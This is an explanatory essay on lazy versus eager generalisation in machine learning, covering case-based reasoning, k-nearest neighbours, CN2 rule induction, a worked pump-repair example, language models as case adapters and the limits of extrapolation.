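# Lazy and eager generalisation: adapting stored cases at query time or learning rules during training

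## Generalising at training time and at query time

Lazy and eager systems both generalise from past examples to solve new problems, but they do so at different times. An eager system turns its examples into a general rule or function before it receives a new problem. A lazy system keeps the examples and generalises from them only when a problem arrives. The terms come from machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs that improve with data.

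A standard illustration uses a program that has recipes for plain pancakes, Dutch apple pancakes and banana pancakes. An eager program has to derive general rules from these three recipes during training, before it receives the next order. The recipes support many different generalisations, so the program has to settle on whether the rules cover other fruit, other kinds of flour or savoury fillings. If someone then orders blueberry pancakes, the rules may or may not cover this order. A lazy program waits until the blueberry order comes in, then looks up the closest recipe, say the plain one, and adapts it by keeping the batter and frying method and adding blueberries.

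The lazy program also generalises, although it never writes down a rule. Reusing the plain batter relies on the assumption that it works for blueberry pancakes too, which is a narrow general claim about pancakes. Waiting for the order doesn't make that assumption true, because when a cook follows the adapted recipe and stirs the berries into the bowl, the batter turns blue. The recipe then needs another change so that the berries go in after the batter is in the pan.

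### The basic terms

A case is a stored record of a past problem and its solution, often including the outcome. Case-based reasoning (CBR) solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past case and adapting its solution to fit. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe this process as a cycle of retrieving, reusing, revising and retaining. The method assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the types of problem a system encounters tend to recur, as Leake (1996) explains in *CBR in Context*.

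Rule induction is an eager method that derives explicit if-then rules from a set of examples during training. A decision tree is closely related. It is a branching series of tests ("does the recipe contain fruit?") with an answer at the end of each branch.

The simplest lazy method is k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which predicts from the k stored examples closest to the query. To guess whether a new customer will like a dish, a k-NN program with k set to 5 finds the five most similar past customers and takes a majority vote. Because k-NN does not adapt what it retrieves, Aamodt and Plaza distinguish such methods from typical CBR, where the system can modify retrieved cases and each case has more internal structure than a labelled list of values.

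A parametric model answers from a fixed set of trained numbers, called parameters or weights, without consulting its training examples. *The General Theory of Localization Methods* (2026) describes this as two steps. The model first estimates its parameters, θ̂(S), from a sample S, and then predicts from the distribution those parameters determine, P(x | θ̂). A k-NN program estimates no such parameters and computes each prediction from the query and the sample together. Although this is called "lazy learning", it may involve no learning step at all.

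Neural networks, including large language models, are parametric models. But a language model can also use examples or facts in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses this ability by fetching relevant text from a store and adding it to the prompt, which gives an eagerly trained model a lazy component.

### Where the terms come from

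The main argument for lazy generalisation is older than the term. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) asked how a person who has been only to McDonald's makes sense of a first visit to Burger King. He answered that the new restaurant reminds the person of the closest earlier experience, which gives them expectations about what will happen next. Schank argued that people have to sort relevant memories from irrelevant ones while dealing with the new event, because they cannot know beforehand which similarities will matter.

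His theory was partly eager, though. Schank proposed that when enough similar episodes accumulate, memory builds a general structure from them and erases that structure's pointers to the individual episodes. Someone who has eaten in hundreds of restaurants mostly relies on a general script and remembers only the unusual ones individually, such as a Boston restaurant called Legal Seafood where customers paid before they ate. Janet Kolodner, in Schank's group at Yale University, later built CYRUS, which Aamodt and Plaza count as the first case-based reasoner. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of the former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance.

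In *Memory-Based Methods for Regression and Classification*, the summary of a 1993 workshop, Dietterich, Wettschereck and colleagues called memory-based methods "lazy" because they wait for the query, and "local" because they use only the data near it. They contrasted them with "eager" and "global" algorithms such as backpropagation, the usual procedure for training a neural network.

David Aha, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, edited a collection of articles on lazy learning in 1997 and did much to settle the term's definition. His paper *The Omnipresence of Case-Based Reasoning in Science and Application* describes a purely lazy problem solver as one that stores its data unprocessed until it receives a request, answers by combining the stored data, and then discards its intermediate results. An eager algorithm compiles the data into an abstraction and keeps only the abstraction for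 later requests. Aha preferred "lazy" to older names such as "case-based", "instance-based" and "memory-based" because those describe only what a system stores, while "lazy" also describes how it processes data.

Aha also pointed out that raw cases can serve several purposes, whereas rules generally serve only the purpose that guided their compilation. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, make much the same argument about language models. A model that has trained on "X is Y's son" can fail to produce "Y is X's parent", although it draws the inference readily when the original sentence is in its prompt. Developers could train on the reversed sentences as well. To do that, however, they would have to guess in advance which questions are going to matter, and a system that retrieves the original text when a question arrives does not need the guess. (The "lazy training"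 of neural network theory is an unrelated term: Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use it for training in which the weights hardly move and the network behaves like a linear approximation of itself around its starting point.)

### Four questions behind the two labels

"Lazy" tends to suggest a system that keeps its examples, relies on the ones nearest the query and can show a person where its answer came from. "Eager" suggests a system that does none of these things. The three properties often occur together, but they don't have to, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

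"Lazy" and "eager" describe when a system generalises, which the type of model does not determine. Decision trees are normally eager. The training algorithm picks tests that work well on average across the training examples, but other tests may be better for a particular query. In *Lazy Decision Trees*, Friedman, Kohavi and Yun (1996) proposed waiting for the query and then building the best tree for that one instance. Their program needs to build only a single path through the tree, which limits the computation, and it copes well when some of the query's values are missing.

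Lazy methods can involve a lot of advance work, such as finding the measure of distance that a k-NN program needs. At the 1993 workshop David Lowe described a classifier that learned how heavily to weight each feature in the distance by testing how well the stored examples predicted one another. Léon Bottou compared images of characters by the activity they produced in the last hidden layer of LeNet, a neural network for character recognition. This was an early use of what researchers now call an embedding, a list of numbers representing an input, arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. A k-NN program that runs on embeddings predicts nothing until it receives a query, but an eagerly trained network has already determined which inputs count as similar. Chris Atkeson argued at the same workshop for setting every parameter of the algorithm by lazy, local methods instead.

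Plain k-NN keeps all its training examples. Aha reported that few machine learning researchers worked with purely lazy algorithms, which use more memory and computing time than necessary. He described many "edited" k-NN classifiers that delete some of the stored examples. Some deleted the examples that the classifier got wrong, on the grounds that these were atypical, while others deleted the examples it got right, on the grounds that atypical examples carry more information about the boundaries between classes. An ordinary neural network keeps no separate record of any example, although its weights can still encode many of them.

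In a local fit, the examples near the query determine the answer. A kernel converts the distance d between the query and a stored example into a weight for that example. The statistical method LOESS uses the kernel K(d) = (1 − d³)³ for distances from 0 to 1, and zero beyond that. Distances are scaled so that the kth nearest neighbour is at distance 1. The weight is 1 at the query, about 0.67 at d = 0.5, and about 0.02 at d = 0.9. LOESS then fits a line to the weighted examples and uses its value at the query as the prediction.

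Eager methods can also be local, and Dietterich and colleagues report several examples. John Platt's network and Wettschereck's algorithm both learned local patches of the data during training. Federico Girosi pointed out that splines, which fit smooth curves to all the data at once, are mathematically equivalent to kernel methods. If the equivalent kernel puts most of its weight near the query, the predictions are local even though the algorithm analysed the whole data set during training. In 1993, it was an open problem whether multi-layer neural networks had equivalent kernels.

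How local a method can be also depends on its distance measure. Bottou showed this with character recognition. With "tangent distance", a measure designed to allow for small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, the single nearest neighbour was enough. With distances taken from LeNet's hidden layer, the method needed roughly 200 nearby examples. LeNet itself, working from the raw features, needed the entire training set. So when a lazy method performs well with very few neighbours, much of its success may come from the design of the distance measure.

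How readable a result is depends little on when the method generalises. Eager learning can produce a short list of rules that a person can read, or a neural network that is close to unreadable. A k-NN program can show the neighbours it used, which Aha calls a precedent explanation, and Leake notes that users may find an actual prior case more convincing than a chain of rules they do not fully understand. When the distances come from embeddings, however, the user can see which examples were closest but not why.

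The table places four familiar systems on all four questions.

| System | When it generalises | Keeps its examples? | Local or global fit | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | At query time, though training may have shaped the distance measure | Yes, all or an edited subset | Local | The neighbours are; the distance measure may not be |
| Decision tree (usual form) | At training time | No | Tests chosen using the whole training set, then one answer per region | Yes, if the tree is small |
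| Neural network | At training time | Not as separate records | Global training; predictions may still depend mostly on similar examples | Hardly |
| Language model with retrieval | At both times | Yes for the text store; not as separate records for the training data | Local choice of text, globally trained weights | The retrieved text is; the model's use of it mostly isn't |

A language model with retrieval is partly lazy and partly eager in every column. If adding retrieval helps such a model in an experiment, the gain could come from delaying generalisation until query time, from access to the original wording, or from a good embedding that another network learned beforehand. These explanations lead to different predictions about the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

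### What "safer in a novel situation" means

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or range than the past data. Inputs can be novel to different degrees. For the pancake program, blueberry pancakes are similar to the stored recipes, a loaf of bread is much less similar, and a question about car engines is unrelated.

Both strategies depend on the future resembling the past. Machine learning commonly assumes that future inputs will follow the same distribution as past ones, as Lampinen and colleagues note, and CBR assumes that types of problem recur. Leake argues that CBR can still be useful for problems quite unlike the earlier ones, because the reasoner can move from simple reuse to more creative adaptation. But CBR systems usually adapt cases using rules that developers have to supply. On the most novel problems, a case-based system may therefore depend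 heavily on general knowledge that developers wrote down in advance, even though stored cases were supposed to reduce the need for it.

Whether lazy generalisation is safer on OOD inputs depends on what "safer" means, and it helps to apply three separate tests.

1. **How large is the error?** Blue batter is a small error and an inedible pancake is a larger one. The test concerns how far the answer is from a correct one, whatever the system reports about its own confidence.
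2. **Does the system signal that the case is unfamiliar?** A k-NN program has an obvious signal available, the distance to the nearest stored example, but in its plain form it makes no use of it. It returns the k closest examples however far away they are, so a program that holds only pancake recipes will answer a request for bread with a pancake.
3. **Can someone trace the mistake and correct it?** If the blueberry recipe came from the plain one, a cook can look at both and find the step that went wrong. A faulty rule is also open to inspection, although changing it may affect every other order that the rule covers. A neural network's weights offer no comparable line to edit.

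A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and which test matters more depends on the setting. A clinic with a doctor on hand might accept fairly large errors from a diagnostic program as long as the program reliably flags unfamiliar patients. If the program acts unsupervised, a flag is of little use unless it also stops the program, and the size of the error matters much more.

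## How a case-based system and a rule learner answer the same problem

A workshop has records of five pump repairs. Each record gives the pump's vibration in millimetres per second, its temperature in degrees Celsius, and the fix the technician wrote down. A sixth pump comes in with a vibration of 8 and a temperature of 88, and its shaft is larger than any in the records.

| Case | Vibration | Temperature | Recorded fix | Distance from the new pump |
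|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 60 | Replace bearing | 0.94 |
| B | 8 | 65 | Replace bearing | 0.66 |
| C | 2 | 95 | Clean filter | 1.06 |
| D | 3 | 90 | Clean filter | 0.77 |
| E | 8.5 | 92 | Realign shaft | 0.19 |

The distance in the last column is the sum of the two differences, each divided by the range of that measurement in the store (7 for vibration, 35 for temperature). For case E this gives 0.5/7 + 4/35, or about 0.19. Only the case-based system uses this distance.

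### The case-based route

Aamodt and Plaza divide the first step of the cycle, retrieval, into smaller tasks. The program identifies the features that describe the problem, finds some plausible candidates and picks the best. Here the features are vibration and temperature, and E is by far the closest case, with B a distant second, so the program proposes realigning the shaft. That answer depends on using only one neighbour. With k set to 3, a k-NN program would collect E, B and D, which have three different fixes, so the vote would tie.

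The distance measure, chosen before the sixth pump arrived, matters just as much. If the workshop's engineer had decided that temperature was irrelevant, B would be the nearest case, at a distance of zero, and the program would propose a new bearing. Aamodt and Plaza call matching on surface features "knowledge-poor". Some systems use much more knowledge to match cases. CASEY, a program Phyllis Koton built at MIT to diagnose heart failure, first uses a causal model of the disease to explain a patient's symptoms, then looks for past patients with the same underlying states.

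The next step is to reuse the case, which requires E's record to hold more than the three values in the table. Suppose it lists the steps of the realignment on a 40 mm shaft: clamp measuring brackets to the shafts, measure how far the pump and motor are out of line, put thin metal shims under the motor, and tighten the coupling bolts to a stated torque. The new shaft is 60 mm, so the program can copy the order of the steps, but probably not the bracket size or the torque.

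Aamodt and Plaza describe two ways to handle such differences. Transformational reuse edits the old solution, using stored operators for particular differences (if the shaft is thicker, change the brackets). Derivational reuse replays the method that produced the old solution, so E's record must also include the technician's reasoning, such as which faults they ruled out. The program would then have someone measure the new pump and calculate the shims from scratch. This takes longer, but it can show that the stored case doesn't apply. If the new pump's shafts turn out to be in line, the reason for E's fix is missing, and the program can drop the plan before anyone carries it out.

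Someone has to test the solution before it can be revised, and most testing happens outside the program. The technician realigns the shaft, restarts the pump and measures the vibration again. In medicine, a treatment can take months to show results. Aamodt and Plaza allow a system to store the case in the meantime if it marks the case as unevaluated. A simulation can sometimes replace the real test. CHEF, a program that planned recipes, simulated each new recipe, used causal knowledge to explain any failure, and added steps to prevent it. It also stored the circumstances of the failure so that it could predict the same problem in later recipes.

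The last step is to retain what was useful. If the vibration drops, the workshop gains a sixth case, F (8, 88, realign shaft), which the program can use for the next pump. If the vibration doesn't drop, the failure is worth storing too. But the store can fill up with cases the program has adapted itself. The lecture notes *Engineering CBR systems* point out that no expert has judged these cases, and that wrong ones progressively degrade the case base. They recommend keeping new cases in a separate file until an expert has checked them. Ian Watson's version of the cycle, set out in *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026), makes this check a separate step, called review, and adds another step for refining the index and the feature weights.

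### The rule learner's route

A rule learner generalises during training, before it sees the query. *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) describes a typical procedure, which other researchers call sequential covering. CN2 looks for a condition that covers many examples of one class and few of any other. It turns that condition into a rule, removes the examples the rule covers, and repeats the search on the rest. When it can find no more good conditions, it adds a default rule that predicts the most common class in the training data. It answers a query by applying the first rule in the list that fits.

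The search for a condition starts with an empty one, which covers everything, and adds one test at a time. CN2 keeps a limited number of the best partial conditions as it goes and scores them by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the covered examples that belong to class i. Lower is better, and zero means that all the covered examples have the same class. The user supplies the points at which the algorithm may divide a numerical range. With cuts at 5 for vibration and 75 for temperature, "vibration of 5 or more" covers A, B and E and scores 0.92, because one of the three has a different fix. "Temperature below 75" covers only A and B and scores 0.

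CN2 also tests whether a condition could have picked out its examples by chance. The test statistic is 2 Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ/eᵢ), where fᵢ is the number of covered examples in class i and eᵢ is the average number from that class in a random sample of the same size. For the rule covering A and B, it is 2 × 2 × ln(2/0.8), or 3.67. With three classes, it must exceed 5.99 to be significant at the 95% level. No condition on these five repairs scores above 3.67, so CN2 would produce no rules at that setting. A cruder safeguard, requiring every rule to cover at least two cases, suits an example this small.

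Now suppose the workshop treats E as noise and leaves it out. The rule "if vibration is 5 or more, replace the bearing" covers A and B, and "if vibration is below 5, clean the filter" covers C and D. The new pump has a vibration of 8, so the first rule applies and the bearing should be replaced. Shaft size doesn't affect the answer because no rule includes it.

Without E, temperature separates the four remaining cases as well as vibration does. "Temperature below 75: replace bearing" has the same coverage and entropy, and the rule that goes with it, "temperature of 75 or more: clean filter", applies to the new pump. So two rule lists that fit the data equally well give different answers, and the learner may choose between them on something as arbitrary as column order. The lists disagree about pumps that both vibrate and run hot, and E was the only record of such a pump.

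Leaving E in the data doesn't help much while the two-case minimum applies. The learner prefers the two conditions with zero entropy, "temperature below 75" for the bearing and "vibration below 5" for the filter. E fits neither, and the minimum prevents it from having its own rule. The new pump also fits neither, so it goes to the default rule, where bearings and filters are tied at two cases each.

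Other eager learners would give the same answer as the case-based system. Clark and Niblett compare CN2 with AQR, their reconstruction of an older algorithm that accepts only conditions consistent with all the training data. Starting from example E, AQR adds tests until it excludes A, B, C and D, which produces the rule "vibration of 5 or more and temperature of 75 or more: realign shaft". The new pump meets both tests. Although AQR forms its rule during training and the case-based program waits for the query, they give the same answer because both rely on E.

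### Whether case E is an error or an exception

If the technician who repaired pump E ticked the wrong box, and the real fault was a worn bearing, the case-based system repeats the mistake for the new pump. The small distance of 0.19 shows that the two pumps have similar readings, but not that E's record is correct. If the record is correct, the rule learner makes the costlier mistake, because the workshop pays for a bearing it didn't need and the shaft stays out of line.

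The five records are not enough to tell which of these is true, but a rough comparison of expected losses can still guide the choice of repair. Let p be the probability that E's fix, realigning the shaft, is right for the new pump, and suppose that the only other possibility is a worn bearing. Let L_r be the loss from realigning when the bearing is at fault, and L_b the loss from replacing the bearing when the shaft is at fault. Realigning has an expected loss of (1 − p)L_r, and replacing the bearing has an expected loss of pL_b, so the workshop should realign whenever p is greater than L_r/(L_r + L_b). If L_b is four times L_r, this threshold is 0.2.

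Neither program does this sum, but retrieving the single nearest case amounts to setting p close to 1, and discarding E as noise amounts to setting p close to 0. A case-based system can also discard E. Aha describes some editing methods that delete misclassified examples, and these would remove E because no other stored case has the same fix. B would then be the nearest case, and the program would propose a new bearing. The methods that delete correctly classified examples would keep E.

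Knowledge from outside the table would help. An engineer knows that a misaligned shaft can cause both vibration and heat, which makes E believable even as a single record. More data would also help. If someone realigns the sixth pump and the vibration drops, there are two realignments among the hot, vibrating pumps, and a rule for them meets the two-case minimum. The rule learner has to run again before it can use the new case.

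Aamodt and Plaza report an early switch from rules to cases at the shipbuilder General Dynamics, prompted by rare but genuine exceptions. Standard procedures covered most problems with fitting mechanical equipment, but the uncommon ones they didn't cover, called "non-conformances", did recur. In 1986 the company's Electric Boat Division started a rule-based system for choosing and adjusting valves in ships' pipelines. The first tests went well, but the system proved brittle and hard to maintain. A case-based replacement came into use in 1990 and handled 20,000 non-conformances between December 1990 and September 1991, saving about 10%, or $240,000. The result is encouraging for CBR, but it is a poor controlled comparison because the earlier program was an expert system whose rules had not been induced by a program, and the developers used those rules to structure and fill the case library.

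### Where adaptation knowledge comes from

The larger shaft is still a problem for the case-based system. Cases A to E contain nothing about how a realignment changes with shaft size, so the program needs a rule such as "for a thicker shaft, use larger brackets and look up the torque for the new size". A developer has to write that rule in advance, so it is as eager as the rules CN2 learns. The rule also has to extrapolate, because the shaft is larger than any in the stored cases.

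In *Learning to Improve Case Adaptation by Introspective Reasoning and CBR*, Leake, Kinley and Wilson call reliance on hand-coded rules a serious impediment, because writing them requires knowledge of the task that may not exist yet.

Adaptation is also harder than measuring similarity. A similarity measure only has to produce a number, and if the number is somewhat off, the program starts from a slightly worse case and may still recover. An adaptation has to produce a solution whose parts work together. A thicker shaft may need larger brackets, which may not fit under the pump's guard. Each new kind of difference can require another rule, and the rules can interfere with one another. *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning* describes Leake's distinction between retrieval distance, which compares problems, and adaptation distance, which compares solutions. For the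 sixth pump, the retrieval distance is only 0.19, but the adaptation distance depends on the shaft, which the retrieval step did not use.

Many practical systems don't adapt stored cases. Aamodt and Plaza mention help desks, where the program finds a similar past problem and the person at the desk decides what to do with it. When its case-based method failed, CASEY ran the full causal model, which was slower, and stored the result as a new case.

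Others have tried to learn the adaptation knowledge, as in Hanney and Keane's 1996 paper *Learning Adaptation Rules from a Case-Base*, cited in *Bridging AI Paradigms with Cases and Networks*. One way is to compare pairs of stored cases and match the differences between their problems to the differences between their solutions. If two past realignments differed only in shaft size and torque, the pair suggests how torque changes with size. The workshop has only one realignment, so it has no such pair. Another option is to store past adaptations as cases. Leake, Kinley and Wilson's *A Case Study of Case-Based CBR* proposes systems whose components themselves use CBR, on the grounds that hand-coding adaptation and similarity knowledge is a large part of the work of building a CBR system. Reusing stored adaptations makes the adaptation step lazier, but the system must have adapted something similar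 before.

### Two kinds of regularity

Leake and Wilson (1999), in *When Experience Is Wrong*, name the two assumptions behind CBR: problem-solution regularity (similar problems have similar solutions) and problem-distribution regularity (new problems resemble stored ones). They stress that neither is guaranteed. A system can also start with enough of both and lose them later, when its users, tasks or surroundings change.

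A developer can check the first assumption on the stored cases by taking each one out in turn and seeing whether its nearest neighbour has the same fix. In the workshop, A and B are each other's nearest neighbours and share a fix, and so are C and D. E's nearest neighbours are B and D, both at a distance of 0.84, and it shares a fix with neither. The assumption therefore holds for four of the five cases but fails for E, in the region where the new pump lies. The check can't show whether E is a false record or a true exception, but it does show that the answer for this pump depends on a single case.

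Whether the second assumption holds for the new pump depends on which features we compare. The pump is close to E in vibration and temperature, but its shaft size is outside the range of the stored cases. If the workshop has just changed suppliers and all its future pumps will have large shafts, the retrieval step will find a close match for every query, but every match will need an adaptation that nobody has tested.

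The two assumptions can fail separately, and each failure needs a different repair. If the workshop switches to a lubricant that changes how hot worn bearings run, the same readings might call for a different fix. The old cases would then be misleading, and collecting more like them would make things worse. If the workshop starts to receive a new type of pump, the old cases are still correct for the old pumps, and it only has to add cases for the new type. Leake and Wilson recommend tracking a system's performance over time to find out when its case base needs maintenance.

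A rule learner's version of the first assumption is that cases on the same side of a cut have the same solution. The learner's default rule gives an answer even when the second assumption fails completely.

### Language models as the adapter

Developers can now use a language model for adaptation, which Bergmann, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *EXAR*, call one of the most knowledge-intensive steps in CBR. They describe prompting the model either with instructions alone or with examples of similar past cases. For the sixth pump, the prompt would contain E's record, the new readings and the shaft size, and would ask for a revised procedure. Nobody has to write the shaft rule, because the model has probably learned something like it from the engineering texts in its training data. Adaptation still relies on general knowledge fixed in advance by training, but engineers can't read that knowledge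 in the weights as they could in the old rule file.

The idea of combining case-based reasoning (CBR) with large language models has spread quickly. *Case-Based Reasoning Meets Large Language Models* (Bach, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda, and later papers have tried using cases as memory for language models and language models as tools for CBR. Retrieving cases and putting them in a prompt is close to ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), as *Optimizing Case-Based Reasoning System for Functional Test Script Generation* (2025) acknowledges. CBR mostly adds the second half of the cycle, where the system corrects the answer and stores it.

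A small experiment in *Case Hallucinations and Steps Toward Repair* (2025) tested the choice of cases separately from their adaptation. Wilkerson and Leake asked language models to triage hospital patients by rating how urgently each needed care on a scale of 1 to 5. Without cases, both ChatGPT and Llama 2 were right for 28% of patients. When a k-NN program supplied the most similar past patient and the model had to adapt that patient's score, accuracy rose to 60% for ChatGPT and 56% for Llama 2. Some of the gain may come from models simply repeating the retrieved score. Results were generally worse when the model had to pick the similar patient from a list, and its choices matched the k-NN program's between 4% and 32% of the time.

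Llama 3 70B, a newer model, had a different problem. When choosing from a list of ten cases, it altered at least one detail of the chosen case, such as a patient's heart rate, in 32% to 68% of selections, depending on the setting. This undermines one of the main attractions of CBR, because the precedent in the explanation is no longer a recorded case. Wilkerson and Leake added a program that compared each chosen case with the originals and sent altered ones back for correction up to three times. In the simplest setting, altered cases fell from 32% to 8%, but accuracy also fell, from 40% to 28%. They suggest that some of the altered cases were useful additions to the store. With 25 test patients, though, the drop in accuracy represents only three patients. All of these models are also far weaker than current ones, so the error rates are probably out of date. The check takes little computation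 and still seems worth making.

In *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse* (2026), Yin and Leake had six language models build their own case bases. After each multiple-choice question, their program stored the question, the model's answer, whether it was correct, and the model's explanation of any mistake. For the next question, it retrieved the most similar past one. Microsoft's phi-4 improved from 78.8% to 90.9% in mathematics. Most gains were much smaller, gpt-3.5-turbo dropped from 66.9% to 64.3% in science, and only four of the eighteen combinations of model and subject differed significantly from the baseline. The test also favoured retrieval, because the questions were grouped by subject and some shared a passage of text, so new questions were likely to resemble earlier ones. In one example, a stored mistake about a passage by President Andrew Johnson helped the model name the passage's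 author in a later question.

It is hard to tell whether a model adapts a case, copies it or ignores it. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, examined 108 retrievals by a program that writes code for data science competitions. The retrieved cases were close in meaning to the new work, with an average similarity of 0.882, but the code overlapped much less, at 0.305. This could reflect a model that takes ideas from a case and writes its own code, or equally one that mostly disregards the case. Stocker leaves the controlled tests that could distinguish the two to later work. The effect of case-based structure may also depend on the model. In *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure*, McConomy, Bond and colleagues ran three frontier models on AI risk assessment, 360 runs in all, and found that the effect of dividing the task into steps in the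 style of case-based reasoning varied between models.

Some developers train the adaptation step instead of relying on a prompt. The test-script system still retrieves past scripts, but its developers fine-tuned the language model to reuse them, first on examples and then with rewards for calling the right functions. They also trained the retrieval step to prefer cases whose scripts resembled the one required, not just cases with similar descriptions, which brings retrieval distance closer to adaptation distance. In *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) go further by turning records of past tool use into training rewards, based on how hard each task was and how it failed. Accuracy rose by up to 5.85 percentage points, and the model's reasoning became 26% shorter on average. By the definitions used here, their method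 is eager generalisation, although they present it as case-based, because what the model learns from the cases goes into its weights before any query arrives.

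## Predictions inside and outside the range of past data

The sixth pump's readings were within the range of the workshop's records, but its shaft size was not. A prediction within the range of past data is called interpolation, and one beyond it is called extrapolation. Waiting for the query can make interpolation considerably easier, but it helps much less with extrapolation.

### What a local fit gains

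A curve that bends a lot over its whole length may be nearly straight over a short stretch. An eager method has to fit the whole curve in advance, which takes a complex function and many examples. A lazy method does its fitting after the query arrives, so it can fit a simple function to the nearby examples.

When the output is a number, k-NN predicts the average output of the k examples nearest the query q:

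ŷ(q) = (1/k) Σ yᵢ, summed over the k nearest examples.

Locally weighted regression, of which LOESS is one version, fits a line instead. With wᵢ as the kernel weight of example i, it chooses a and b to minimise

Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − a − b(xᵢ − q))².

The prediction is a, the height of the line at the query. If b is fixed at zero and the k nearest examples have equal weights, the formula reduces to k-NN. The main choice is how wide to make the kernel. As *The General Theory of Localization Methods* explains, a narrow kernel leaves too few examples and overfits, while a wide one underfits because it includes examples that the simple function can't describe.

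Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2022), in *Generalization Properties of Retrieval-based Models*, proved a version of this trade-off for classification. Their method retrieves the training examples within a radius r of the query and trains a small model on those alone. They assume that in every such neighbourhood some function from a simple class does almost as well as the best function from a much larger class. Without its constants and smaller terms, their bound is

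extra loss ≤ ε(r) + M(r) + C/√N(r),

where the extra loss is measured against the best single function from the larger class. The term ε(r) is the cost of using a simple function across the neighbourhood, and M(r) is the cost of judging the query by its neighbours. Both typically grow with r. N(r) is the number of examples that almost every neighbourhood contains, and C reflects the complexity of the simple class, so the last term shrinks as r grows. A global fit avoids the first two costs, but it needs the larger class, whose complexity term is much bigger. With a well-chosen radius, the local method can therefore do better.

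The bound is an average over queries from the same distribution as the training data, and it assumes that every query has at least one stored example within r. It gives no guarantee for a query far from every stored example.

As the bound predicts, Basu and colleagues found that accuracy first rose and then fell as the neighbourhood grew, and that it fell more sharply for linear models than for small neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of image, the small network MobileNetV3 had an accuracy of 65.80% after ordinary training. Fine-tuning it for each query on the retrieved images raised accuracy to 82.78%. A much larger model reached 90.45%. Their resources allowed only one run. They also retrieved the images using features from ALIGN, a separately trained model, so some of the gain may come from ALIGN's eager training.

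A purely local method is likely to do poorly where training examples are sparse. One remedy is to learn a representation from the whole dataset first and then fit locally within it, which makes the system partly eager.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has five examples, with y = 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The outputs are the squares of the inputs, but the system is given only the examples. It receives one query inside the range, x = 2.4, and one far outside it, x = 10. If the pattern continues, the correct answers are 5.76 and 100. But the five points are equally consistent with a quantity that stops growing at 16, such as the volume of water in a tank that holds 16 litres.

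| Method | Prediction at x = 2.4 | Prediction at x = 10 | Error at x = 10 if the squares continue | Error at x = 10 if y levels off at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line fitted to all five points, 4x − 2 | 7.6 | 38 | 62 | 22 |
| Mean of the two nearest neighbours | 6.5 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 3.5 |
| Line through the two nearest neighbours | 6.0 | 58 | 42 | 42 |
| The rule y = x² | 5.76 | 100 | 0 | 84 |

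At x = 2.4 both local methods are more accurate than the global line, and the local line is the most accurate. Locally weighted regression with the LOESS kernel and k = 3 gives the same local line, because the third neighbour is at the edge of the kernel and has zero weight.

At x = 10, the ranking depends on how y behaves beyond x = 4. The nearest neighbours are now x = 3 and x = 4, and their mean is 12.5. They would be the same at x = 1,000, so the prediction would still be 12.5, and an average can never exceed the largest value in it. If y continues to follow the squares, this prediction is far too low and the rule y = x² is exactly right. If y levels off, the prediction is only slightly wrong and the rule is the worst of the four.

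The choice between the neighbour mean and the squares rule can be made by comparing expected errors, as in the pump example. If p is the probability that the squares continue, the expected error is 84(1 − p) for the rule and 87.5p + 3.5(1 − p) for the neighbour mean. The rule has the lower expected error when p is above about 0.48. An estimate of p has to come from knowledge of the process, because all five data points fit both possibilities.

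Predictions outside the range of the data depend on the form assumed for the function, and delaying the fit doesn't supply that form. The difference at x = 10 therefore comes from the assumed form, not from whether the method is lazy or eager. A lazy program could fit a quadratic at query time to the three nearest points, (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 16). It would recover y = x² and predict 100. An eager decision tree whose last branch held the examples at x = 3 and x = 4 would predict 12.5, the same as the lazy neighbour mean.

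### Why more data inside the range may not help

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, put this argument on a formal footing. Take two candidate functions that differ by an average (root mean square) of ε inside the training range, and suppose there are n observations with noise of standard deviation σ. Then for any statistical test that tries to tell which candidate produced the data, its chance of being right is, for at least one of the two, no more than

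Φ(√n ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the limit is about 60%, only a little better than a coin toss. Cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out examples from the same range, is subject to the same limit.

With 10,000 observations the limit rises to about 99%, so more data can separate two given candidates. But there are always other candidates that agree even more closely inside the range and diverge outside it. A few observations just outside the range often help more than extra data inside it. In the squares example, a single reading at x = 5 would probably show which pattern holds, since y should be 25 if the squares continue and 16 if it has levelled off.

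One experiment used x² and the exponential function 4^(x−1), which are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and close in between. At x = 10, the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. The researchers trained models on noisy values of x² between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of both x and y, the right form for a power of x, had an average error of 3.2%. A line fitted to the logarithm of y alone, the right form for an exponential, had an error above 9,999%, and an ordinary neural network had an error of 85.1%.

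Inside the training range, these two linear fits had errors of 1.0% and 3.2%. A careful modeller who tried both could therefore have picked the right one in this case, but would first have had to think of both forms.

### The cost of many features

Local methods also get weaker inside the range of past data as the number of features grows, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. Suppose the examples are spread evenly and a cube-shaped neighbourhood has to hold 1% of them. With two features, the cube has to span 10% of each feature's range. With 20 features, it has to span 79%, because 0.79²⁰ is about 0.01, so the neighbourhood can include examples far from the query.

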